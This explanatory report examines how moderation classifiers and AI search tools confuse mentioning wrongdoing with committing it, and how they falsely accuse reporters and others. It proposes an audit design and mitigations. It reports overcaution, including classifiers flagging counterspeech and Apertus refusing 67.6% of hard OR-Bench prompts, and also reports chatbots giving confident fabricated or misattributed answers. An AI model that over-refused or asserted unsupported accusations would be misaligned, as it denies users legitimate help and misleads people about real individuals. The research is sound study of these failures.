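Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. The distinction also applies to whole statements. If Lorenz calls Marta Silva a parasite in court, he uses the insult, and Keller mentions it when she reports what he said. If a social network's moderation software reacts only to the insult, it will flag both statements.

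Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, measured this with counterspeech, meaning replies that oppose hateful or false claims. One reply in their data explains that the charge that Jews are born greedy comes from medieval stereotypes. The researchers paired such replies with the statements they answered. The two texts usually shared a phrase, and the longest one averaged between three and four words. They then gave both texts to widely used classifiers and language models. Some of the results for hate speech were:

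| System | Replies classed as hateful | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT trained on ToxiGen | 24.4% | 77.8% |
| Perspective (toxicity score) | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |

These models are now old, and the margins of error were 5 to 10 percentage points. But the first two systems flagged at least a fifth of the people who were arguing against hatred, and missed much of the hatred. One fake-news classifier flagged 98% of the replies that corrected a false claim.

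In a separate test, the researchers asked the language models directly whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language. GPT-4 mistook 20% of the replies to hate speech for uses. It wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had misread, compared with 4.5% of those it had read correctly. This supports the idea that the wrong flags come from confusing mention with use, although some replies may just be harder to judge in either test.

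Two of their findings look unfavorable for court reporters, who have to quote accurately and are supposed to keep disapproval out of the story. The classifiers were more likely to flag replies that contained quotation marks. For misinformation, GPT-4's error rate was 25% with quotation marks and 9.8% without, perhaps because people tend to quote word for word when the words are especially bad. The classifiers also made fewer errors when a reply expressed strong disapproval, with words such as "fake" or "lying". The data contained only replies, not news reports, so the effect on journalism is an inference.

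### Teaching the distinction

Gligorić and colleagues also tested a remedy. They gave GPT-4 a definition of use and mention, told it that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful, showed it some examples and asked it to reason step by step. The share of replies it classed as hateful fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, and the share it classed as misinformation fell from 10.2% to 4.2%. The instruction alone, without the examples or the reasoning, produced about half the improvement in each case.

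But GPT-4 also caught slightly fewer hateful statements after the change, 77.6% compared with 80% before. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what people post. With a thousand hateful posts and a thousand replies, it would spare 73 more replies and let 24 more hateful posts through. If hateful posts outnumbered replies by more than about three to one, the additional hateful posts let through would outnumber the replies spared. A platform might still prefer the change, since deleting a reply punishes the person who objected.

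Later research suggests that a better prompt may not always be enough. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 posts with slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed as expressions of pride or friendship. At least five people from the relevant community had judged each post, and no system's decisions reliably matched their judgments. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions, and some systems were unaffected because their policy is not part of the prompt. Reclaimed slurs are harder to judge than quoted ones, though, because the speaker is actually using the word. Whether it is an insult can depend on who is speaking, which a post often doesn't reveal.

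Including examples in a prompt can also make moderation worse. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), human annotators flagged 2.4% of a set of random posts. Google's open model Gemma 3 flagged 28% of them when its prompt contained typical examples of violations, and 55% when it contained what the paper calls contextual examples. Gemini 3.5 stayed below 6% throughout. Examples helped GPT-4 avoid flagging counterspeech but led other models to flag harmless posts, and the choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of prompt.

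A moderation system can avoid these false alarms by flagging very little, but then it misses abuse. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that two moderation models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful items. One general-purpose model with few false alarms failed to flag a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools, which was worded without slurs or swearing. A low error rate on quoted abuse is therefore of little use unless the system also catches politely worded abuse.

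*Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) presents a test that counts both missed misogyny and condemnations mislabeled as misogyny. The test sentences are in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English in Latin letters, and include 72 pairs in which the same slur appears once as misogyny and once in a condemnation of it. A system gets credit for a pair only if it labels both sentences correctly. The best of five simple classifiers labeled 93% of the sentences correctly but only 82% of the pairs. A frontier language model labeled everything correctly, including the pairs without slurs. The researchers had used that model to help create the test, so they treat its perfect score as an upper limit.

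Their labels raise a more serious problem for news reporting. In the paper's recurring example, "Calling a woman [slur] is wrong" counts as harmless and "She was called [slur]" counts as misogyny. But the second sentence could just as well come from a witness, or from Keller's account of what the witness said. The language model marked two sentence patterns as borderline because they reported a slur without condemning it. A system that passed this test perfectly would have learned not to flag people who denounce abuse, but it might still flag people who only report it.

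Whether a moderation system should flag a mention also depends on the rule it is supposed to apply. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) gave models a rule under which content was unsafe only if it contained usable instructions for something harmful. Some models also blocked requests that merely referred to a harmful procedure. According to the paper, a real platform might want this, but overcautious decisions can also keep advertisements away from harmless pages. This matters to news sites because they depend on advertising and cannot cover crime without naming it.

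### A news report that Facebook removed

In January 2022 an Urdu-language newspaper in India reported on Facebook that a Taliban spokesman had announced the reopening of schools for women and girls in Afghanistan. The post praised nobody, but Facebook's owner, Meta, removed it under its ban on praising dangerous organizations and penalized the person who had posted it. The newspaper appealed, and a second human reviewer confirmed the removal.

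Meta restored the post only after its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, took up the case. The board ruled in September 2022 that the removal was wrong because Meta's rules allowed people to report on such groups. Meta had removed the newspaper's post even though both the rule and human reviewers were in place. A bank relies on the same kind of safeguard when it counts on an analyst to notice that Anna Keller is only the author.

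## What audits have measured and whether the error is systematic

The known cases prove that AI systems sometimes falsely accuse people who report, investigate or suffer crimes, but not that the error is systematic. It would be systematic if AI systems falsely accused people who write about or work on crime more often than other people who are about as well known and have their names on about as many articles or documents.

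An error can be common without being systematic. If a chatbot falsely accused 5% of crime reporters and 5% of sports reporters, it would do a lot of harm, but writing about crime would not be the reason. If the rates were 0.3% and 0.1%, the error would be rare but systematic. To measure such rates, researchers need an audit, a planned test that puts many comparable queries to a system and counts its errors.

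### Why lists of incidents cannot settle the question

Incident databases collect only the false accusations that somebody noticed and reported, so they have no denominator from which to calculate a rate.

The people who notice a false accusation are also not typical of everyone accused. Suppose a chatbot falsely accuses 1% of people in every profession, including ten of 1,000 crime reporters and ten of 1,000 plumbers. Eight of the ten reporters find the accusation by searching their own names, and five of them get a story published. Two of the plumbers find theirs, and neither calls a newspaper. The database then contains five reporters and no plumbers, although the risk was the same for both.

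Something like this probably happened with Martin Bernklau, who had searched for his own name, and with the designer AI Mode accused, whose own newspaper reported the error.

Counting database entries is unreliable too. According to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organizations respond to AI failures, Arve Hjalmar Holmen's case has one record in the AI Incident Database and another in the OECD's, so anyone who merged the two without checking for duplicates would count it twice. The study also labels Holmen's record as a product restriction, but the restriction in the underlying article was Apple's suspension of a news summary tool, which had nothing to do with him. Old cases also reappear as news. Ibrahim reported Bernklau's case in May 2026, almost two years after Bernklau found the accusations.

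### Personal facts in a model's memory

In *What Should LLMs Forget?*, Staufer (2025) measured which true facts language models had stored about individuals. Staufer tested 15 models, with between 410 million and 70 billion parameters, on 200 people from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Half the people had a high web presence and half had a low one. The tests covered five facts about each person: occupation, language, birthplace, gender and citizenship.

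The models did not have to write anything. Staufer put the right answer and 100 wrong ones into sentences such as "Simone de Beauvoir was born in Paris", in 11 different wordings, and calculated how probable the model found each sentence. To correct for what a name merely suggests, such as a nationality, the score uses scrambled versions of it ("Enaj Doe" for Jane Doe):

score = average NLL with scrambled names − NLL with the real name

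NLL is the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model assigns the sentence a higher probability. (The published formula also includes a generic subject, "This person", but it cancels out at the setting Staufer used.) A high score means that the real name makes the answer more probable than a look-alike name does. If the right answer has the highest score, the model has memorized the fact.

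Llama 3.1 8B had memorized 38.8% of the facts about well-known people and 22.4% of those about lesser-known people, averaged over all the wordings. When Staufer counted a fact as memorized if any single wording succeeded, the figure for well-known people rose above 80%. An audit that uses only one wording could therefore miss much of what a model has memorized.

The method could be useful for studying role confusion. Staufer's dataset covers 243 kinds of fact, including "convicted of", though that was not among the five tested in the experiment. But the method ranks answers on the assumption that one of them is right. If researchers ranked offences for Anna Keller, the invented court reporter, one would come first even if the model gave them all very low probabilities. They would instead have to measure how much her name raises the probability of any offence and compare that with the increase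 for a sports reporter's name.

The sample is also a poor match for people like Keller, because Staufer measured web presence by Wikipedia coverage and not by bylines.

At least one developer has tested directly for false accusations. Before releasing Apertus 1.5, a family of open models from Switzerland, its safety team tried to make the models defame private individuals, according to the technical report *Apertus 1.5* (2026). The team used a two-stage prompt that assumed a nonexistent lawsuit, and also looked for biographies that identified a real person but misstated facts about their life. They tested in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian.

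The models declined to write about the person in the vast majority of cases. They almost always rejected the invented lawsuit, except in Serbian, the test's example of a language with little training text. The report gives neither counts nor the people's occupations, so readers can't tell whether reporters fared worse than anyone else.

The refusals may also reflect general caution rather than an understanding of who did what. On the hard part of OR-Bench, a test of unnecessary refusals, the larger Apertus model refused 2.9% of prompts early in its later training and 67.6% at the end. Some of those prompts should be refused, so the increase is more meaningful than the final figure. An audit that ignored refusals would give a perfect score to a model that never accused a court reporter only because it refused to discuss anyone.

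Standard benchmarks are less useful here than their labels suggest. Apertus's developers list HalluLens as part of their evaluation for defamation, but its test with invented names uses businesses, events and product brands, and no people (*HalluLens*, 2025). *HalluEntity* (2025) is more relevant because it has 18,785 annotated details from biographies that ChatGPT generated, but it was designed to compare methods of detecting errors and does not compare crime reporters with anyone else.

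### Filling a gap from memory

In AI search, the model is also given text. *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested whether a familiar name leads a model to add things that the text doesn't contain. The study paired each of 995 people with heavily viewed Wikipedia articles with up to four control names. One shared the person's first name, another shared the surname, a third differed from the full name by a single edit, and the last was an unrelated name from the same region and gender.

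Each celebrity and the matching controls appeared in identical short texts. Some texts contradicted the facts about the celebrity, for instance by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. Others gave no relevant information and said only that the person had joined a community choir. The models had to work out the person's occupation, age group and country from the text alone, and could answer "cannot determine".

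When the text contradicted the models' memorized facts, none of the three (Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna) gave the memorized answer. When the text didn't give a celebrity's occupation, age group or country, Claude and Gemini still didn't fill them in from memory. GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the celebrity's real occupation in 17.0% of cases, age group in 14.9% and country in 6.8%, compared with zero for the unrelated names. For example, it labeled Sheryl Crow an entertainer when the text stated only that she likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden.

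These results make it less likely that a current model would contradict a clear article because the model associates Keller's name with crime. If her report plainly identifies her as the author and Peter Lorenz as the defendant, the model should follow it. The risk is greater when software has removed her byline label and the passage doesn't name the offender.

The model would also add different information from memory in Keller's case. Of the 359 answers that GPT-5.6 Luna gave without support from the text, 98.6% were true of the celebrity, because models contain a lot of information about celebrities. They may contain little about Keller and only associate her name with courts and fraud.

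Another of Wang and Song's experiments is relevant to people whose names only appear near an offender's. The models rated job applicants' leadership from one to ten. When a sparse profile mentioned that the applicant had once briefly met a celebrity at an airport, GPT-5.6 Luna's rating rose by 0.19 points. In a detailed profile, the same sentence lowered it by 0.25. Claude's and Gemini's ratings hardly changed. Luna's changes are small and in opposite directions, but an irrelevant encounter should not have affected its ratings at all.

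GPT-5.6 Luna's rate of unsupported occupations rose by 12.4 percentage points when the instructions promised a bonus for every answer other than "cannot determine", and by 8.7 points when they warned that annotators with low accuracy would be removed. Adam Kalai and colleagues predicted this behavior for models that get no credit for abstaining.

But each text was about a single ordinary person, so the models could not confuse that person's role with someone else's. The labels were also harmless, and developers may train models to be more careful about calling someone a criminal than about calling someone an entertainer.

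### Turning an allegation into a fact

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave AI tools longer and more realistic material, like what an investigative reporter might collect. They assembled 300 documents, mostly news articles and court papers, about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM five questions, from very broad to very specific, using 10, 100 or all 300 documents. ChatGPT accepted no more than 100, which left 40 answers in total.

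Twelve of the 40 answers (30%) contained at least one hallucination, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 45%. The share was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM, which links its statements to passages in the documents. That gap could be due to chance, since NotebookLM's share is two answers out of 15. A single researcher annotated all the answers, and the team describes its findings as directional.

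The kind of error is more informative than the rate. The tools overinterpreted documents, for example by naming an intended audience when the text contained nothing about one. They also dropped attributions, so that a senator's opinion at a hearing became a plain statement about TikTok's dangers. They seldom invented people or numbers.

This is the viewpoint distortion that Ramnath and colleagues found in summaries of conversations. In a trial report, such an error would be unfair to Lorenz if the court later acquitted him, but it wouldn't present the prosecutor as the offender. The study is therefore better evidence that models lose track of who said something than that they lose track of who did it. Its questions covered arguments and testimony, not anyone's guilt, and 40 answers would be too few to reveal an error that happens once in a hundred.

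### Answers about the news

The largest test of this kind is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC and other members. In May and June 2025, 22 organizations in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists evaluated 2,709 answers in 14 languages.

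| Type of significant problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any | 45% |
| Sources missing, or not supporting the answer | 31% |
| Accuracy | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |

The EBU calls these errors "systemic", meaning that they occur with every assistant and in every language and organization it tested. Such errors can still affect crime reporters no more than anyone else.

Two of its examples come close to role confusion. In one, ChatGPT attributed a description of a minerals deal as "balanced and fair" to Volodymyr Zelensky, although the article it cited had correctly attributed the words to Ukraine's economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had a significant problem with the quotations, but this figure also includes altered and invented ones.

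The other example concerns Peter Sullivan, whose murder conviction a British court quashed after he had spent more than 38 years in prison. ChatGPT claimed that the police reopened the investigation after his exoneration, but they had reopened it while his appeal was still under way. A BBC journalist judged this materially unfair to the police. The reported mistake was about timing, even though a model might easily call the wrong man a murderer in a story about a wrongful conviction.

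The questions came from real audiences and were not designed to reveal role confusion. Most concerned world affairs, such as tariffs, NATO and the pope. "What did Marine Le Pen do?" involved a criminal case, but it was about the defendant. The EBU's accompanying *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) sorts errors into dozens of types, but none covers a person's role in a crime. The closest are wrong relations between entities and wrong attribution of quotations. If an assistant had called a reporter a fraudster, the error would have been counted only as part of the 20% for accuracy.

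The figures are also old. The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier, and the share of answers with a significant problem in its results fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. Because error rates can change this much in six months, a figure from mid-2025 is not a reliable guide to the models of late 2026. In October 2025 the EBU (2025) was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, but it seems not to have published another round. When it called for stricter rules on AI and news in July 2026, it still relied on the 2025 results, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

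A newer American test, from August 2026, deals with blame more directly. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes how the broadcaster worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, to write questions based on false claims. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, for example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed it. This question casts the victim as the attacker, though the victim is a country rather than a person. Huo's *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. An audit of role confusion should therefore test the two kinds of product separately. Results for a false claim that fact-checkers have already refuted may not apply to a claim about a local reporter that nobody has examined.

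The Tow Center at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked them to identify each article, its publisher and its web address. *Chatbots Churn News, But How Accurate Are They?* reports that the tools were wrong about six times in ten. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* adds that they tended to give definite wrong answers instead of declining. Failing to connect an article to its publisher is similar to failing to connect it to its author, but it doesn't follow that the tools would mistake the author for the article's subject.

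### The comparison nobody seems to have made

None of these studies compares crime reporters, prosecutors or detectives with similar people in other fields, and no other English-language audit appears to do so. A broadcaster or data protection authority in Germany, where Bernklau's case began, could have run one that went unnoticed abroad. Until such a comparison appears, systematic error is a plausible hypothesis with some support from experiments on other kinds of facts.

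In a good test, researchers would pair each real crime reporter with a colleague at the same newspaper who covers sport or business and has a similar number of bylines and a similar amount of biographical information online. They could pair prosecutors with government lawyers who handle civil cases. They should analyze each profession separately, because a high error rate for reporters could otherwise hide a low one for prosecutors.

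The two names in each pair should also be similar in frequency and origin. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) explains why names are useful in audits, citing a 2004 experiment in which employers responded differently to fictitious résumés with racially suggestive names. It also warns that a name rarely conveys only one thing. In this test, a common name makes a name collision more likely, and a name from a minority group might attract accusations because of prejudice.

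Each system would get queries in both directions:

- From the person to the crime: "Who is Anna Keller of the regional newspaper?"
- From the crime to the person: "Who emptied the widow's savings account in the case at the regional court?"

The second direction needs a different control, since a sports reporter's name has no reason to appear in an answer about fraud. Researchers could ask comparable questions about the partner's own articles, such as who bought a house or who scored a goal. If systems wrongly named the author equally often there, the problem would be a general confusion about bylines. AI-generated answers have described two Australian reporters as house buyers, which suggests that this is a real possibility.

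Researchers would run every query several times, because the same system can give different answers to the same question. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different birthdays for Kalai. They would also run each query with web search on and off. A difference between crime reporters and their partners that appears without search must come from the model itself. If it appears only with search, the likely cause is the retrieved pages or how the model processes them.

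Two people would then independently record the role that each answer gives the person it describes, without knowing which group that person belongs to. This requires removing the names first, and a human should check the result because software alone may miss some. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* that 12 language models detected unusual names 20 to 40% less often than familiar ones when the context was ambiguous.

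The coders would count refusals separately and check every accusation against public records, because a few people in either group may have a conviction. They would also separate role confusion from name collisions and fabrications. The researchers should commit to their analysis in advance, as Wang and Song did when they explored their data on 300 celebrities, then fixed their hypotheses before testing them on the other 695.

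### How many names the test needs

Let p₁ be the rate of false accusations among crime reporters and p₂ the rate among their partners. A standard formula gives the approximate number of people needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Using 1.96 gives the test at most a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists. Using 0.84 gives it 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the assumed size. For rates of 3% and 1%, the first factor is 7.84, the bracket is 0.0291 + 0.0099 = 0.039, and the squared difference is 0.0004. The result is about 765.

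| Rate among crime reporters | Rate among partners | Names needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | about 430 |
| 3% | 1% | about 765 |
| 0.3% | 0.1% | about 7,830 |

Nobody knows which row is realistic, so a small pilot should come first. With 765 names per group and rates of 3% and 1%, researchers would expect about 23 false accusations in one group and eight in the other. With only 100 names per group, the expected counts would be three and one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If a system accused none of the 765 reporters, its true rate would probably be below 0.4%. That would reassure an individual reporter, but it would not rule out a threefold difference between two very low rates.

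Repeated runs cannot replace additional people, because answers about the same person tend to resemble each other. If r is the correlation between two such answers, m answers about each of n people are worth only

nm / [1 + (m − 1)r]

independent answers. With ten runs for each of 765 people and a correlation of 0.5, the 7,650 answers are worth about 1,390. Even an unlimited number of runs would be worth no more than 1,530.

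The design has two groups of 765, two query directions, and ten runs, each with search on and off, for a total of 61,200 queries per system. Wang and Song sent about twice as many to each of their models over two days, so the test is feasible. Assembling 765 well-matched pairs of reporters would take far more work than running the queries.

### Generating accusations about real people

If the rates are 3% and 1%, a single run would produce about 30 false accusations against real people, most of whom know nothing about the test. The researchers would have caused these accusations, even if nobody else ever read them.

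Careful wording removes part of the problem, because neither kind of query has to make an accusation. A query in the first direction contains a name but no crime, and a query in the second contains a crime but not the reporter's name. Companies may store queries, so a leading question such as "Was Anna Keller convicted of fraud?" could put the accusation into their records, and Google has already displayed suppressed names in a feature that lists other people's searches. Bernklau's case suggests that leading questions make matters worse, so they are worth testing, but researchers can do that with open models on their own computers. Staufer's method is suitable because it scores sentences and generates no text.

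To test the step in which a model reads retrieved pages, researchers can write fictional trial reports and randomly assign invented names to the reporter, the prosecutor, the victim and the defendant. Random assignment makes this a stronger test of cause and effect than any matching of real reporters. It cannot show what a model learned about real reporters in training, so it would replace only part of the audit.

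Asking everyone for consent could distort the result, because reporters who have already seen a false accusation about themselves might be especially keen to take part. The audit would then have the same problem as the incident lists. A reasonable alternative is to proceed without asking, publish only totals, and afterwards privately tell each person whom a system accused. Some would rather not know, but they cannot ask for a correction to an accusation they have never seen, and a stranger may see it first.

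The researchers should also report the accusations to the companies, but only after the last query, because a correction partway through would change the system they are testing. If the queries take only a few days, the delay is short. Publishing the names with the false claims would be worse than reporting at either time, because AI search could then repeat the claims. Other researchers could still check the results through access to the data under a confidentiality agreement.

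## Which training, retrieval and publishing practices reduce the error

A false accusation against Anna Keller can begin in the training text, the pages a search returns, the sentence a model writes, or the layout of her own newspaper's website. Each of these has remedies, but researchers have mostly measured their effects on ordinary factual questions or on how often AI search links to a page, so their effect on role confusion has to be inferred.

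### Training data

Newspaper chains print the same article on many sites, and developers usually remove most of the copies before training. This would not help Keller much. Suppose her chain runs each of her reports in four papers. Removing the copies cuts the crime stories with her byline from 1,600 to 400, and those that name Peter Lorenz from 20 to five. The ratio is still 80 to one, and the ratio predicted errors in the experiments on overshadowing. Removing copies should help more against a false accusation that many sites have repeated. It can also make errors more likely if the software keeps the copy whose byline has lost the word "By".

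Developers could also change how an author's name appears in training text. The software that turns web pages into training text could put "Author: Anna Keller" above each report, which would give the model her role along with her name. It could instead leave her name out, but then the model would never learn that she wrote the articles. Even leaving it out would not fully remove the link between her name and crime, because readers' comments and colleagues' posts would still mention her alongside trials. When Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the documents that contained both halves of a fact, OLMo 2 still learned many of the facts.

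A model may also have learned almost nothing about Keller except the subject of her articles. Biographical text addresses this weakness. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that text from which the model has to infer her role would be more effective than another plain statement that she is a reporter. But developers would need such text about thousands of little-known people, and not all of them would welcome it, since a burglary victim, for example, probably wants less about the burglary in the training data.

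### Rewarding a model for not answering

Ordinary grading encourages models to guess, and developers can change the grading. In reinforcement learning, a model answers many questions and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs one point and an abstention earns *a* points. A guess that has probability p of being right then earns 2p − 1 points on average, so guessing beats abstaining only if

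p > (1 + a) / 2

*TruthRL* (2025) compares three values of *a*: −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Under the scoring above, a model should guess when it is more than 25%, 50% or 75% sure, respectively. Penalizing abstention led to more false answers, rewarding it led the model to abstain too often, and a value of 0 gave the best balance. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for abstaining can significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The effect of any reward for abstaining depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, so these findings conflict less than they seem to.

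The best balance also depends on the question. A threshold of 50% may suit questions about films but is far too low for accusations of crime. A larger penalty for wrong accusations would raise the threshold, but it would also lead to more refusals about people whose convictions are public record, including politicians whom voters have good reason to ask about.

A high threshold works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Ni and colleagues adjusted models' confidence using the popularity of the names in the question and answer and the number of documents in which both appeared. Across six models and three sets of questions, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254. But right answers in their data tended to appear with the subject in more documents than wrong ones did, so the adjustment treats a high count as evidence that an answer is right. Keller's name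 appears alongside crime in hundreds of documents, so the adjustment could make a false accusation against her look more reliable.

### Editing or deleting what a model has learned

Researchers can change a trained model's answer about one subject by editing some of its parameters. Zhang and colleagues report that such edits work best in the lower layers, but their experiments found associations from co-occurrence mainly in the middle layers. An edit could therefore make a model describe Keller as a reporter without removing the link between her name and fraud.

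The model may have stored no accusation to delete, only a link between Keller's name and trials. Deleting everything connected with her name would also remove the correct answers. Someone also has to discover the error before anyone can correct it, and a new model trained on the same articles could repeat it.

### When search helps and when it misleads

Search helps most when some page contains the answer. The FActScore test checks individual facts in biographies of people who have Wikipedia articles. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* shows error rates on this test from 3.7% to 37.7% across seven models. *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* covers five of the seven, with rates from 1.0% to 5.7%. Even if the two missing models had the highest error rates without browsing, the average for the other five would have fallen from 5.5% to 3.0% with it.

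But a search may return pages on the right subject that don't contain the answer. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives the example of a question about how much a company raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The retrieved text covered 2018 but didn't mention fundraising, and the model answered that the company had raised no money when it should have said that the documents didn't settle the question. AI Mode also had relevant pages that didn't contain the answer when it named a newspaper designer as Cheryl Grimmer's killer.

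A model given search results can still answer from memory. For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) collected 158,099 answers to commercial questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. In 46% of the cases where ChatGPT named a brand, no page supported the mention. Developers may train models to be more careful with people's names than with brands, and the study used a small ChatGPT model, GPT-5.4 nano. Still, a system that searches could name an offender who appears in none of the pages it found.

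### Labels, author pages and identities

Copying the byline onto every passage of an article protects Keller as long as the label "Author" stays with her name. It adds only a few words to each passage, but a search for her name will then return more text about crime.

A retrieval system could also follow the link in the byline to Keller's author page before writing about her. Volpini, Raad and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Linked Data as a Memory Layer for Agent-Orchestrated Retrieval*, tested a similar idea. They work for WordLift, a company that provides structured data for websites. One format in their test added JSON-LD, a block of code in which a site can label its author, headline and other details without showing them to readers. Another was a rewritten page with a summary in ordinary sentences, visible links to related pages and instructions for AI agents. A language model scored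 the accuracy of the answers to 349 questions from 1 to 5:

| Format of the page | One search | Agent that can follow links |
|---|---|---|
| Plain page | 3.62 | 4.36 |
| Page with JSON-LD | 3.89 | 4.40 |
| Rewritten page | 4.69 | 4.70 |

By these averages, JSON-LD added 0.27 points to a single search (0.17 in the paper's text), and the rewritten page added 1.07. With plain pages, an agent that could follow links did much better than a single search, which suggests that fetching an author page may help.

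The researchers acknowledge that the test favoured the rewritten pages, because they had derived both the pages and the correct answers from the same data. The agent could also search that data, which may explain part of its advantage. The questions were about restaurants, legal terms, outdoor gear and articles on web marketing, but the result fits Keller's situation, in which a single sentence about her job would supply the information the model lacks. Fetching the page takes extra time, and it does not help a victim or a detective who has no such page.

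When two people share a name, the system should determine which person each fact is about before it writes anything. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) describes a test of memory systems, which store facts from past conversations for an AI assistant to use later. The researchers put ten conversations into one store of 13,435 facts. For questions about speakers who shared a name with someone else, 54.3% of the prompts sent to the model contained a fact from another speaker's conversation. Using the recorded source of each fact to filter by conversation partner reduced this to 30.1%, and the system still found as many of the facts it needed.

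A store can also give each person a longer name. In an example from *DeepRefine* (2026), software replaces "Ray Taylor" with "Ray Taylor (1888-12-01 to 1952-02-15)", so that a second Ray Taylor would get a separate entry. Newspapers seldom print a living person's date of birth, but a town and an occupation might be enough. "Ashley MacIsaac (fiddler, Cape Breton)" is hard to confuse with a man from Newfoundland. Longer names, like the name matching that banks use, do not reduce role confusion.

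Filtering sources has a similar limit. A system that excluded anonymous social media posts would have avoided the false claims that Arsen Ostrovsky had faked his injuries at Bondi Beach. It would still retrieve Keller's reports, because they appeared in an established newspaper. A strict filter could also exclude the page that corrects the error. For example, a list of approved outlets might leave out Martin Bernklau's own blog, which describes his work better than most news sites do.

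### Checking the sentence before anyone reads it

Before showing an answer, software can find every sentence that connects a named person with a crime and compare it with the passage it cites. It should check whether the passage states that this person committed this act, and whether it reports a suspicion, a charge or a conviction. If the software checked only that the name and the crime appear in the same passage, it would approve a false accusation against Keller every time.

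A specific check would probably have stopped AI Mode's answer about the designer, but perhaps not Hoodline's headline about the district attorney. Hoodline's software was apparently working from merged text that seemed to accuse him. The check therefore needs the original page, or at least text that still has its labels.

Such a check will also block some accurate sentences. Suppose a system produces 10,000 sentences about named people and crimes, and 100 of them name the wrong person. A check that catches 90% of the errors and wrongly stops 3% of the accurate sentences would block 90 false accusations and 297 true statements, and ten false accusations would get through. This may be reasonable, because someone who doesn't get a true sentence can usually still open the article, whereas MacIsaac lost a concert because of a false one.

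The system could also require stronger evidence for criminal claims than for others. It might write "convicted" only if a court record or two independent reports support it. Two newspapers that carry the same agency story would count as one report, since both would repeat any mistake in it. This rule would mainly affect local news. Often only one reporter attends a trial at a regional court, so the system would omit many correctly reported convictions.

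### How ChatGPT came to refuse certain names

Blocking a name is the crudest check, because it doesn't depend on what the sentence means. In late November 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that the chatbot stopped with an error message whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed five other names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

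A fixed filter outside the language model ended the chats, whatever they were about. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that it reacted even when someone asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. The filter didn't apply to OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build the models into their own products, so those products could still display false claims that ChatGPT no longer could.

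The name of Hood, the Australian whistleblower, was probably the first that ChatGPT blocked. Ars Technica noticed the block in mid-2023 while writing about his dispute with OpenAI, and suggested that it dated from April of that year. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* says a reader pointed it out about a month after Hood threatened to sue. The blocks that became news in 2024 therefore at least partly continued an earlier fix.

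The reasons for blocking the other names are less certain. Turley, a law professor, had complained publicly that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment scandal about him. He told 404 Media that he had not sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using European law to have ChatGPT's data on him deleted. Zittrain, also a law professor, had made no known complaint, and Techdirt found no explanation for blocking Faber's name. The name of Mark Walters, a radio host who sued OpenAI, was not blocked.

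Mike Masnick of Techdirt objected that Ars Technica was only speculating about the reasons for the filter. Ars Technica's reporter, Benj Edwards, replied in the comments that the filter's purpose was known and that OpenAI had not disputed his account. The timing makes Edwards's explanation convincing for Hood, but the explanation is little more than a guess for Zittrain and Faber.

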